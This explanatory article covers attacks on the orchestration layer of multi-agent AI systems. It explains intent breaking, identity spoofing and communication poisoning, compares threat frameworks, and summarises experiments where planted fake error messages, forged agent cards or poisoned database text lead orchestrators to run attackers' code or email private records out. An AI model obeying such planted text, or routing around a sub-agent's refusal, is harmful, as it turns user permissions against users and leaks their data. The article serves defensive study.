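# Security risks of orchestration layers in multi-agent AI systems: intent breaking, identity spoofing and communication poisoning

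## How orchestrated AI agents work and what an attacker can influence

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models that divide a task and exchange instructions and results. One component, the orchestrator, usually splits the task, chooses which model acts next, sets that model's instructions and permissions, and combines the results. The orchestration layer consists of the orchestrator and the plans, messages and descriptions it works from. An attacker who can influence this layer can cause harm even when each model does its own job properly, such as sending private records to a stranger or running a malicious program on the user's computer. The attacker can do this by changing an agent's goal, impersonating an agent or user that the system trusts, or corrupting the information the agents exchange.

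Such systems are in everyday use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its Research system around a lead agent that hands parts of a question to other agents working in parallel. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, cite a 2026 survey in which 57% of professionals reported having AI agents in production, though that figure does not separate teams of agents from agents working alone.

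### Agents, tools and sub-agents

An agent is a language model that can plan and act through tools, such as a web browser, a database connection or an email account. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the tool the model picked and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists planning, memory and tool use as the typical capabilities of an agent. It adds that the language model decides the application's control flow, meaning which agents and tools to call and in what order. Programmers write the control flow of conventional software in advance, but an agent's control flow depends partly on what the model reads during the task, so a stranger's text can affect it.

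An orchestrator treats other agents much as a single agent treats its tools. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early design from Microsoft Research in which an orchestrator directs four sub-agents. One operates a web browser, one opens files, one writes code and one runs it. The orchestrator doesn't have to choose among dozens of small actions such as clicking or scrolling. It only has to pick the agent with the right general skill, and that agent works out the details. The sub-agent that runs code contains no language model. It executes what it receives, so any judgement about whether a program is safe has to come from elsewhere in the team.

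### Three ways of deciding who acts next

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish three arrangements.

The simplest way to order the agents' turns is a fixed rota, or round robin. The developer sets the order at the start, and no model chooses which agent goes next. An outsider cannot change the order, but each agent still sees part of what the others have written and done, which can affect what it does on its turn.

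In a hub-and-spoke design, a central orchestrator agent has information about all the sub-agents and picks the next one at every step. Two runs of the same task can take different routes because each choice depends on the results returned so far.

The most elaborate version gives the central orchestrator a task ledger, a written record of what it knows and intends. Magentic-One is the standard example. On receiving a request, its orchestrator writes down the facts it has, the facts it must look up or derive, and some educated guesses. It then reads the description of each team member and drafts a plan in ordinary prose. After that it works in rounds, and in each round it answers five questions for a second record, the progress ledger:

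- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once it passes a small threshold (two in the published experiments), the orchestrator reviews what may have gone wrong, revises the ledger and the plan, and starts again. All agents clear their working context when the plan changes.

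When Fourney and colleagues replaced their orchestrator with a basic one that only picked the next speaker, performance fell by 31% on validation questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the size of the difference may not carry over to current systems. The source of the five answers matters for security. The orchestrator bases them on the ledger and the conversation so far, and the conversation includes whatever the sub-agents have fetched from the web or from files.

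### Data and coordination metadata

Agents exchange both data and coordination metadata. Data is the content of the work, such as the text of a document, the rows of a database or a finished summary. Coordination metadata is everything that steers the work, including plans, progress updates, error messages and the orchestrator's descriptions of its agents. For example, a contract returned by a file agent is data. If the agent can't open the contract and returns an error message instead, that message is metadata, and the orchestrator will probably change its next step in response.

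Developers can label data and metadata separately in the message format, but a language model processes both as text. Triedman and colleagues argue that the models behind today's agents cannot tell data from metadata, or harmless input from malicious input. An agent can therefore treat a document that imitates an error message as a real one.

This matters more because orchestrators react to error messages, and much of their usefulness comes from doing so. Web pages move, files come in unexpected formats, and code often fails on its first run. In Magentic-One, the agent that runs code reports its errors so that the agent that wrote the code can fix them. The logs of Fourney and colleagues also contain workarounds that nobody had programmed. With the two coding agents removed, the file agent read a program and worked out what it would print. The remaining agents searched for an online PDF viewer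 when the file agent was removed.

An attacker can exploit the orchestrator's readiness to try something else after a failure. Suppose that a file contains a fake error message that names a supposed remedy. The file agent opens the file and accurately reports what it found. The orchestrator takes the report as evidence of a real failure and calls another agent to apply the remedy, which is the action the attacker wanted. The orchestrator may still be pursuing the user's goal, believing that the remedy will help it open the file. Triedman and colleagues attribute the attack's effectiveness to this responsiveness to error reports. It also makes defence difficult, because an orchestrator that ignored every reported error would resist the attack but abandon much of its ordinary work.

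### A task with no attacker

A small system in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how often components accept what others send them without checking it, even in a routine task. The user asks the system to send a summary of all job-applicant information to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The system has an orchestrator, a database agent that can query the applicant records, and a notification agent that can send both Slack messages and emails. The steps below come from a run without an attack, and the right-hand column marks each point where one component acts on what another has sent it.

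| Step | What happens | What the receiver accepts unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user gives the orchestrator the request. | The request comes from someone entitled to make it. |
| 2 | The orchestrator asks the database agent for the complete applicant records. | The orchestrator speaks for the user. |
| 3 | The database agent runs a query and receives the records. | The stored text is applicant information and nothing else. |
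| 4 | The database agent returns the records to the orchestrator. | The reply is complete and unaltered. |
| 5 | The orchestrator has a language model condense the records. | The summary is faithful to the records. |
| 6 | The orchestrator tells the notification agent to send the summary to Julie, and includes the summary in the message. | The whole message, summary included, is the user's instruction. |
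| 7 | The notification agent posts the summary on Slack and returns a confirmation. | The message went to Julie and to nobody else. |

The task ends when Julie receives a few lines about three fictional applicants. The assumptions in the table are all reasonable. A system that stopped to verify all seven would need a person present for most of the run, which would defeat the purpose of automating it.

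In a real hiring system, applicants would write some of the stored text, in cover letters or on application forms, so people outside the company could legitimately put words into the database. Those words are data at step 3, but by step 6 they are part of a message that the notification agent treats as a command, because each sub-agent in systems of this type treats the agent that called it as its user. The text has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and whether anyone should trust that source. Peters-Gill and colleagues went on to exploit this loss in an attack on the same system.

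### Planted instructions and confused deputies

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone else plants them in content that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or an applicant's cover letter. The user is then the victim and may never see the planted text.

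Researchers disagree about whether "indirect prompt injection" covers attacks that involve several agents. Triedman and colleagues use the term for attacks on one agent's reasoning, so they treat redirecting an orchestrator, which targets the coordination between agents, as a new kind of attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues borrow their phrase "control-flow hijacking" but describe their own attack as an indirect prompt injection that crosses from one agent to another. The broader usage is simpler, because in both cases an outsider plants text and a model acts on it. The narrower usage is a useful reminder that protecting a single agent may leave the hand-overs between agents unprotected.

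Either way, the attacker usually gains by using someone else's authority. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, a term Triedman and colleagues trace to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a trusted component with high privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. In OWASP's example, an attacker gets an agent with wide access to a database to run queries that the attacker could not run directly. In the hiring example, a job applicant has no right to send email from the company's account, but the notification agent does. If planted text led that agent to email an outsider, a check on whether the agent may send email would find nothing wrong, because the permission is genuine.

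In a multi-agent system, a sub-agent can pass on a request that an outsider planted in a web page or file by repeating it in its report. The request then appears to come from a trusted agent, so the next agent has less reason to distrust it than if it had read the original source.

### Agents from other organisations

One research team built all three agents in the hiring example, but a company might want its orchestrator to call a messaging or payment agent that another firm runs. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for doing so. Google released it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. A2A now belongs to the same foundation as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A handles communication between independent agents.

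The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations back the A2A protocol and lists uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Huawei, for instance, has made A2A its standard for communication between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps. The foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in promoting it, but its examples name specific products.

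Under A2A, each agent has an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that gives its name, skills, address and login requirements. A call to an unfamiliar agent goes roughly as follows. The orchestrator gets the provider's address from a registry or the user and requests the card. The card's free-text fields go into the orchestrator's working context, alongside the user's request. The orchestrator then decides whether the agent suits the task and, if so, sends it the work. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that all of this can happen without human review.

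Version 1.0 of the card has 14 fields, eight of them compulsory. The agent's owner writes the name, description and list of skills in ordinary language. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that a routing agent reads the skills field when deciding whether to send the agent work, and calls the sample requests in that field "closer to product copy than to documentation". The card is therefore coordination metadata written by an unknown party, who has a commercial motive to be chosen and may also have a malicious one.

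The orchestrator has little besides the agent's card to judge it by. The A2A Project describes the remote agent as "opaque" because the caller does not need to know its internal workings, memory or tools. This suits companies that want to cooperate without revealing how their products work, but it also prevents the caller from checking the card against the agent's internals. The standard allows providers to sign their cards cryptographically, which can show who published a card but not whether its claims are true.

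### Three kinds of attack

Each class of attack has a natural place in the hiring example.

**Intent breaking** means manipulating an agent's goals or plan so that it pursues the attacker's aim instead of the user's. It could occur at step 6, where text planted in the summary might lead the notification agent to add a second recipient.

**Identity spoofing** means posing as a trusted agent or user, using a false label or stolen credentials. If the company found its notification agent through A2A, an impostor with a convincing agent card could take that agent's place before step 6 and receive the applicants' details in a normal request.

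**Communication poisoning** means inserting, altering or corrupting messages between agents so that the receiver acts wrongly. Step 4 is an obvious target because an attacker who changed the database agent's reply could remove an applicant from the list or add a fake one, and every later step would still run correctly.

OWASP includes all three in its numbered catalogue of threats to agents, but they overlap. Intent breaking is a result, while identity spoofing and communication poisoning are ways of interfering, so one incident can easily involve several. For example, an impostor might join the team and send a false status report that causes the orchestrator to change its plan.

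Intent breaking, identity spoofing and communication poisoning all involve an outside party who deliberately interferes with how agents coordinate. That party may control only a web page or a database entry, or may publish their own agent. Jailbreaking, in which users try to talk their own model out of its safety rules, is a different problem because the user is the attacker. An agent that deceives its user or pursues a harmful strategy unprompted is also a different problem. OWASP's summary table lists such conduct separately, as behaviour that develops "without direct malicious input", but its longer description of the same category also mentions attackers who use prompt injection. In practice, an investigator who finds that an agent has sent data to the wrong address may have to search everything the agent read before ruling out an attacker.

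## Threat models used to analyse these attacks

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, who might attack it, what the attacker can reach, and which parts the analyst trusts to work as intended. In a short threat model for the hiring example, the company wants to keep the applicants' records private and to send the summary only to Julie. The attacker is an applicant, who can write anything in a cover letter but can't log in to the database or alter a message on its way between agents. The analyst trusts the network, the database software and the code of all three agents.

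The choice of which parts to trust matters as much as the choice of attacker. Suppose the company tests hundreds of malicious cover letters and none of them makes the notification agent email an outsider. This is evidence about attacks by applicants, but not about attacks by a dishonest supplier who runs the notification agent, because the threat model assumed that agent was trustworthy. Two research teams that assume different attackers can reach opposite conclusions about the same product without either making a mistake.

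OWASP breaks threat modelling into four questions, borrowed from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what is the team building, what can go wrong, how will the team respond, and was the analysis thorough enough? The published catalogues of threats to agents help mostly with the second question. An analyst can check a design against them, but still has to decide which attackers are realistic for that design.

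### OWASP's catalogue

OWASP first published its threat guide in February 2025. Version 1.1, from December 2025, describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, and sorts them using questions about the system. Intent breaking is relevant if an agent works out its own steps, identity spoofing if the system relies on logins to verify users, tools or services, and communication poisoning if several agents interact. An orchestrated system with outside agents meets all three conditions.

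T6, intent breaking and goal manipulation, covers attacks that change an agent's planning, reasoning or self-evaluation by exploiting the lack of separation between data and instructions. OWASP treats it as an extension of prompt injection because an attacker can change the agent's goals over a long task as well as its next action. In one scenario, the attacker adds small sub-goals to the agent's plan one at a time. The agent drifts from its original objective while its reasoning still appears logical, so a reviewer who checked the steps one by one could easily approve them all.

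T9, identity spoofing and impersonation, covers attackers who get past authentication and act as an agent, a user or an external service. Version 1.1 also includes the theft of an agent's formal identity, such as its account in Microsoft's Entra login system. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker finds a long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to act as the agent across several company services until someone revokes or replaces the token. Training the model to resist planted instructions wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to manipulate a language model.

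T12, agent communication poisoning, covers the manipulation of channels between agents to spread false information, disrupt work or influence decisions. In one scenario, an agent waiting for its peers to validate a request receives forged consensus messages stating that they have done so, and grants access although they never checked the request.

Three neighbouring entries cover much of the same ground:

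- T13, rogue agents, concerns malicious or compromised agents that work inside the team but outside normal monitoring.
- T14, human attacks on multi-agent systems, concerns people who exploit delegation between agents. An attacker might pass a request back and forth between two agents until the system grants it, on the assumption that an earlier check had approved it.
- T16, insecure inter-agent protocol abuse, concerns flaws in the use of standards such as MCP and A2A. In one scenario, a malicious agent exploits a missing check to approve the deletion of data without the user's consent.

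These entries classify attacks by different criteria. T6 describes a result, T12 what the attacker tampers with, T13 the attacker's position, and T16 a technical weakness. A single attack can fit all four.

### From 17 threats to the Top 10

OWASP also publishes a shorter list of the risks it considers most critical, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It developed the list with more than 100 experts and released it on 9 December 2025 as the 2026 edition (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes version 1.1 of the longer catalogue as a minor update to align it with the new list.

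The definitions suggest the following correspondence.

| Catalogue entry | Closest Top 10 entry | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| T6, intent breaking | ASI01, agent goal hijack | T6 also includes trapping an agent in endless self-review, which paralyses it without giving it a new goal. |
| T9, identity spoofing | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | ASI03 also includes permissions that an agent inherits by accident, with no impersonation. |
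| T12, communication poisoning | ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | ASI07 concentrates on missing protections, such as encryption, sender authentication and checks on what a message means. |

Goal hijack is the closest match. Microsoft summarises it as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content, which describes T6 equally well.

Of the three attacks, identity spoofing matches its threat-model category, ASI03, least closely. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates ASI03 with a programming assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where companies store their code. During a hand-over, the token leaks to an orchestration agent that should have few privileges. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it uses the token to make a private code repository public. The orchestration agent is a confused deputy,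 but the attacker has not impersonated anyone, so a perfect identity check at every step would have let the request through.

A false identity can also fall outside ASI03. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI07, an attacker copies a genuine agent's descriptor, registers a fake agent with it, and receives coordination messages from agents that accept the fake as a peer. In the longer catalogue, this would clearly be T9. Sotiropoulos also lists A2A agent cards among the external components covered by ASI04, the supply chain entry. If a company assigned each Top 10 entry to a different team, three teams could each have some responsibility for a forged card, and each might reasonably expect another to deal with it.

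### STRIDE and MAESTRO

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed long before language-model agents existed, is a checklist of six security threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An engineer draws a diagram of the system's parts and asks which of the six threats could affect each one.

STRIDE covers identity spoofing under spoofing and altered messages between agents under tampering, but intent breaking fits less well. When an orchestrator revises its plan because of a fake error message, every program has still run as written and every permission is genuine. An engineer could classify this as tampering or elevation of privilege, but neither category would lead them to check whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.

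Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE and five other established methods leave gaps of this kind. They struggle with agents that act unpredictably, with goals that become misaligned, with attacks on machine learning such as poisoned training data, and with agents that interact. Huang's alternative, published by the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025, is MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each:

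1. Foundation models, the language models themselves.
2. Data operations, including databases and the stores from which agents retrieve documents.
3. Agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, the servers and cloud services on which agents run.
5. Evaluation and observability, the tools that test and monitor agents.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers.
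7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, applications and other agents.

Unlike STRIDE, MAESTRO specifies which layers of a system to examine and lists threats specific to agents. In the hiring example, an analyst would examine the stored cover letters at layer 2 and, at layer 7, a notification agent found through a public registry. Huang's threats for layer 7 include goal manipulation, agent impersonation, a compromised registry and inaccurate descriptions of what an agent can do. An engineer using STRIDE would find some of these threats only if they already knew that such registries and descriptions existed.

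MAESTRO has gaps in its coverage of orchestration. Its "orchestration attacks", at layer 4, target systems such as Kubernetes, which manage software across many servers, rather than agents that assign work to other agents. None of the 13 threats at layer 7 is tampering with messages between agents, so it would help analysts to use STRIDE's tampering category as well. Using both is consistent with Huang's description of MAESTRO as an expansion of the older methods.

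OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but chose not to organise its own catalogue around it, because it thinks formal methodologies can put off newcomers and because MAESTRO covers many conventional threats that the catalogue leaves to other documents. OWASP advises practitioners to pick whichever method suits their organisation. Its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies the catalogue to systems with several agents but predates version 1.1 of the catalogue.

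### Scoring the risks with AIVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) lists ten core risks and provides a method for scoring them. The scores help a company decide which problem to fix first, which a catalogue alone doesn't do. Version 0.8 was released on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*) and was still the current version in the middle of the year, according to the security vendor Spektion.

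AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way of rating a software flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Spektion says it combines the CVSS score with a separate score for agentic risk, a multiplier for the level of threat and a factor for the defences in place. The agentic risk score is based on ten features that can amplify a flaw's effects. The same flaw can therefore score higher in an agent with wide access than in one that can do very little.

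This works most naturally for a known defect in a particular product. An orchestrator's tendency to act on a plausible error message is harder to score, because it may not correspond to a single defect that a vendor could fix. OWASP also cautions about the difference between ordinal and interval scales. Ratings can rank risks without establishing how far apart they are, so a score of 8 needn't mean twice the danger of a 4.

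OWASP lists ten core risks in descending order of severity, as judged by experts. The fourth, "Agent orchestration and multi-agent exploitation", covers attacks on how agents interact, coordinate and communicate. Examples include injecting messages, corrupting a shared knowledge store, rerouting a workflow, and replaying old login tokens. In one scenario, attackers capture tokens from a long-running automation agent and use them weeks later to push malicious software into a live system. OWASP distinguishes this risk from cascading failures, the third on the list, in which errors spread from agent to agent.

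Identity impersonation comes fifth in the AIVSS list and goal and instruction manipulation comes last, while goal hijack is numbered first in the Top 10. The two lists divide the same attacks differently. If planted text leads an agent to email private records to a stranger, for example, the case could count as tool misuse, the top risk in AIVSS, because the harm came through the email tool. A category's position on either list is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous its attacks are.

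These frameworks also do not independently confirm one another. AIVSS draws on MAESTRO for its description of an agent system, and Huang wrote MAESTRO and published the AIVSS announcement. Michael Bargury co-leads AIVSS and, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, sat on the expert review board for the Top 10. All of the frameworks list impersonation as a serious threat, but their agreement reflects the judgement of an overlapping group of specialists.

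### Four attackers

The catalogues sort attacks mainly by what goes wrong. Researchers who run experiments have to be more specific about what the attacker controls at the start, because that determines which defences could work. Four starting positions cover most of the research on orchestration.

| What the attacker controls | Reach | What the attack assumes | Property under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
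| Content only | A web page, email, file or database entry that an agent will read | A model will treat part of the content as an instruction or a genuine status report | Control-flow integrity: untrusted data should not add steps to the plan derived from the user's instruction |
| An agent's label or card | The name, description, skills or registry entry by which others choose the agent | The orchestrator relies on this text without checking it | Authenticity: the agent chosen should be the one described |
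| The message channel | Messages in transit, which the attacker may read, change, delay, invent or replay | The messages lack adequate encryption, integrity checks or sender authentication | Integrity and confidentiality of messages |
| A participating agent | Everything the agent receives, and every message it can send in its own name | Other agents trust members of the team | Soundness of the joint result, and confidentiality of whatever the team shares |

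An attacker who controls only content has the least access and needs no account on the system. The fake error message that Triedman and colleagues described requires only this level of access. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train teams of agents, also attributes the spread of such text to agents' trust in one another's output. Even with so little access, an attacker could take over the user's computer with a single file if the team includes an agent that runs code.

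An attacker who controls a card can influence the orchestrator before it decides which agent to call. In AIVSS, OWASP lists misleading cards as a form of impersonation, in which an agent misrepresents its capabilities, origin or affiliations to gain trust. Because the orchestrator reads the card's free text, the card's author also has some of the powers of an attacker who plants instructions in a web page. If the orchestrator picks the agent, the attacker also gains a place in the team.

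The attacker on the channel is the most familiar from network security, and the usual remedies are encryption and signed messages. How much this attacker matters depends on where the agents run. A company that calls other firms' agents over the internet has a channel to defend, whereas three agents inside one program on one machine may offer an outsider no channel to intercept.

Zhang groups a compromised sub-agent and a message poisoned in transit under one heading, an adversarial agent in the team. Separating them is more useful for anyone choosing defences. Message signatures can stop an outsider who alters a message, but they offer little protection against an attacker who controls a participating agent, because that agent signs false messages with a valid key.

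Larger teams give every attacker more opportunities. Zhang argues that each new sub-agent brings its own access to tools and that the number of message flows grows faster than the number of agents. If any agent can write to any other, four agents have six possible pairings and ten have 45. In a strict hub-and-spoke team, each sub-agent adds only one link, but every link leads to the orchestrator. Some systems also create sub-agents while a task is running, and nobody can audit in advance how well they isolate those agents from one another.

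### One message under several headings

A variation on the hiring example shows how much the categories overlap. Just after the orchestrator receives the applicants' records, a forged message arrives under the database agent's name. It says that Slack is unavailable and that company policy in such cases is to email the full records to an address given in the message. The orchestrator accepts this, changes its plan and tells the notification agent to send the email.

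The attacker inserted a message between agents, which is communication poisoning (T12), and put a false sender's name on it, which is identity spoofing (T9). The orchestrator then pursued the attacker's goal, which is intent breaking (T6). T16 also applies if the protocol does not verify senders, and T13 applies if a compromised agent wrote the message. An engineer using STRIDE would record spoofing, tampering and information disclosure. All of these labels are correct because they describe the attacker's route, disguise and position as well as the outcome.

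Now suppose the company requires every agent to sign its messages. The forgery fails because the attacker doesn't have the database agent's key. But an applicant could type the same false notice into an application form. The database agent would retrieve it with the other records and pass everything on under its own valid signature, and the orchestrator might respond exactly as before. The user's goal would then be lost even though nobody had impersonated an agent or altered a message in transit. The signature shows which agent sent the text, but to stop this attack the orchestrator would also need to trace the notice back to the applicant.

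OWASP's own examples also overlap between categories. One of its scenarios for identity spoofing is an indirect prompt injection, in which planted text tricks an agent into sending malicious emails on behalf of a legitimate user. The Top 10's definition of goal hijack, as quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, includes "forced agent-to-agent messages" among its techniques, which would also fit under insecure inter-agent communication.

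People can label cases consistently even when categories overlap, provided they agree on a rule. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari reviewed 85 papers and gave each one a primary vulnerability type. A second reviewer independently coded 15 of the papers and agreed on the type in 94% of cases. However, a single primary label hides the rest of the attack. A tally that files the forged Slack notice under goal hijack won't count the identity spoofing, and one based on the point of entry may not count the goal hijack.

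### Frequency and success

None of these frameworks measures how often attacks occur or succeed. Most of OWASP's scenarios are short hypothetical stories that explain a mechanism. AIVSS ranks attacks by severity using expert opinion, which is reasonable for setting priorities when data are scarce, but experts can rate an attack highly even if nobody has yet carried it out.

Claims about real-world attacks need checking for each entry in the Top 10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of the list that "These are not theoretical risks." For goal hijack, they cite EchoLeak, in which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. For identity abuse and inter-agent communication, they mention leaked credentials and spoofed messages but name no incidents. Such incidents may well have happened, but the announcement doesn't include enough detail to look them up.

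Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1. About 66% concerned the inputs that a model perceives, including prompt injection and jailbreaking, while 4.7% concerned harmful actions such as tool misuse. The reviewers say this distribution doesn't match real-world risk. They may be right, but their figures measure only what researchers chose to study, and the review contains no independent measure of risk for comparison.

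The quality ratings are a better guide to how far experiments can stand in for data from live systems. On a scale from 0 to 5, the papers averaged 4.1 for the clarity of their threat models but only 2.9 for real-world applicability, the lowest of the four criteria. Researchers usually specify their attacker well but are less successful at showing that the attack would work outside the laboratory.

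Orchestrators have received especially little attention. Zhang matched attacks to the parts of a multi-agent system and found that most published attacks target messages or tools, while attacks on orchestrators and on agents' roles were "barely studied in our pool". The pool contained 84 works collected up to 4 May 2026 for a survey of training methods, with security as a secondary topic, and Zhang warns against reading the survey's counts as estimates for the whole field. In Zhang's example of an attack on an orchestrator, a poisoned summary leads it to create the wrong sub-agent or send a task to the wrong place. Zhang found no published method of training an orchestrator to resist this.

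## Experiments on redirecting the orchestrator

In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues found that one hostile file or web page could often make a team of agents run a malicious program on the user's computer, even when the individual agents resisted simpler attacks. Later experiments used the same weakness to steal private records and to change a team's answer to a factual question. The newest models tested ignore planted commands much more reliably, but an orchestrator may still accept a false report passed on by one of its sub-agents.

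### Running a stranger's program

The attacker in the March 2025 study can only write a file or web page and wait for the user to ask the team of agents to work with it, for example to summarise it. The attack succeeds if the planted text leads the team to call an agent that can run code and that agent then runs the attacker's program.

Triedman and colleagues tried to redirect the orchestrator in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three toolkits for building teams of agents. AutoGen supports a team that takes turns in a fixed order, a hub-and-spoke team and the ledger-based Magentic-One, so they could compare orchestrators using the same models. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

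The researchers compared their attack with direct and indirect prompt injection. Their attack succeeded even in systems whose individual agents resisted both kinds of injection. A team of agents can therefore run the program even if none of them obeys every command it reads, so making individual agents more resistant may not solve the problem.

The study describes a run of the system by its action trace, the ordered record of what the agents do. In simple notation:

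T(q, E) = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here q is the user's request, E is the set of files and web pages the team can reach, and each a is one step, consisting of an agent and its action. Suppose the attacker alters one page, changing E to E*. The new trace T(q, E*) is hijacked if the altered page causes it to include an unsafe action that serves the attacker and that the user did not request in q.

An orchestrator can take different routes on two harmless runs, and a broken link may force it to call an extra agent, so a difference between traces doesn't prove that it was hijacked. If a user asks for a summary of a file, a normal trace might contain a call to the file agent followed by an answer. If the orchestrator had been hijacked, the trace would also contain a call to the coding agent and the execution of the attacker's program. Each step might look reasonable on its own, so an investigator would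 have to compare the whole trace with the user's request.

### Two sets of success rates

The study's versions report different average attack success rates. Version 1, dated 15 March 2025, gives a range of 45–64% in its text but no success rates in its abstract. Each figure in that range is one orchestrator's average across all the models tested with it. The abstract of a later version gives 58–90%, depending on the orchestrator, but covers only GPT-4o and attacks through web pages.

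Some of the averages in version 1 also seem to be wrong. For web attacks on AutoGen's three orchestrators, it gives averages of 58%, 64% and 58%, but the results for the individual models average about 67%, 70% and 77%. The lower numbers match the results for local files, so they may have ended up in the wrong rows. If so, the 45–64% range understates how well the web attacks worked.

These rates describe models from 2024 and toolkits from early 2025, so they are not a sound basis for estimating the risk of a current product, although the mechanism behind them has persisted.

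### How a team fails when its agents behave well

A file agent that accurately reports a fake error message hasn't followed the attacker's instructions, so it would pass if tested alone. The system fails when the orchestrator treats the report as trusted information about the task's progress.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) uses the term "laundering", credited to Triedman and colleagues, for the way planted text gains credibility when a trusted agent repeats it. The coding agent has even less reason to object to the request because it comes from the orchestrator, which normally acts for the user.

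Triedman and colleagues found that a team of agents could run the malicious program even though individual agents refused to perform harmful actions. An agent's refusal covers only its own part of the work. Unless the harness stops the whole task when an agent refuses, the orchestrator can treat the refusal like any other obstacle and try another agent.

Better training for the file agent would do little, because the orchestrator still wouldn't know the error message's provenance.

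### The Trail of Bits demonstrations

*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in July 2025, describes small agent teams that the company built as targets for hijacking. The company used Google's Agent Development Kit, which Triedman and colleagues had not tested. The demonstrations show what can go wrong but don't include success rates.

The simplest setup has an orchestrator, an agent that browses the web and an agent that runs code. A malicious page makes the browsing agent hand work directly to the coding agent, so the attack doesn't depend on a bad decision by the orchestrator. Trail of Bits concludes that high-privilege agents shouldn't trust unchecked output from low-privilege agents. It recommends labelling each input with its source, adding to the label as the input passes from agent to agent, and blocking forbidden handovers.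 Ordinary software should do the blocking, because an attacker can also mislead a language model that does the checking.

In other demonstrations, the harm comes some time after the attack. In one, a web page's text causes the browsing agent to save a false user preference in its memory. Nothing harmful happens until the user asks about a second page and the agent acts on the preference, so an investigator who looked only at the second page might miss the cause. Trail of Bits suggests limiting memory to a few predefined values, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit for a weather assistant.

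Trail of Bits also warns against cycles, in which one agent's output becomes another's input and then returns to the first. Its coding agent could create web pages that the browsing agent then visited, so one planted page could lead to the creation of another. Removing the cycle would make such chains shorter and easier to trace, but it would prevent a team of agents from building a website and then testing it.

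One of the teams used a language model to screen web content for security. This check failed because the attacker's text was in the link the user supplied, and the designers had assumed hostile text would come only from web pages. Trail of Bits recommends putting security controls in the orchestration layer, where they can cover every agent and source, and treating each agent as though an attacker might already control it.

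It also raises the question of whether developers need several agents. Many tasks suit a fixed workflow that uses a model at only one or two points, which leaves an attacker fewer model decisions to redirect.

### Stealing records through an orchestrator

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) used planted text to steal data rather than to run a program. Their basic team resembles the one in the hiring example, with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that sends email. The database has a public table with employees' departments and a private table with their social security numbers.

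The team also had a safeguard that earlier experiments on database agents had lacked. Its database agent could reach the private table only when the user had permission to see it, so no request from an attacker without permission could extract the numbers.

The attacker therefore needed a privileged user's session. They planted text in the public table, perhaps as a junior employee or through a customer complaint form. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question about departments, the database agent read the planted text and collected the private numbers as well. Its reply led the orchestrator to tell the notification agent to email the numbers to the attacker. The access control worked as designed, since the user was entitled to see the data, but the database agent had become a confused deputy, using that user's access on the attacker's behalf.

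Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knew how the private table was organised and one for an attacker who did not. They ran each version ten times for every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, which gave 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. The table shows roughly how many questions users would have to ask, on average, for each leak. The ranges cover the three database sizes.

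| Model | Attacker knows the table's layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
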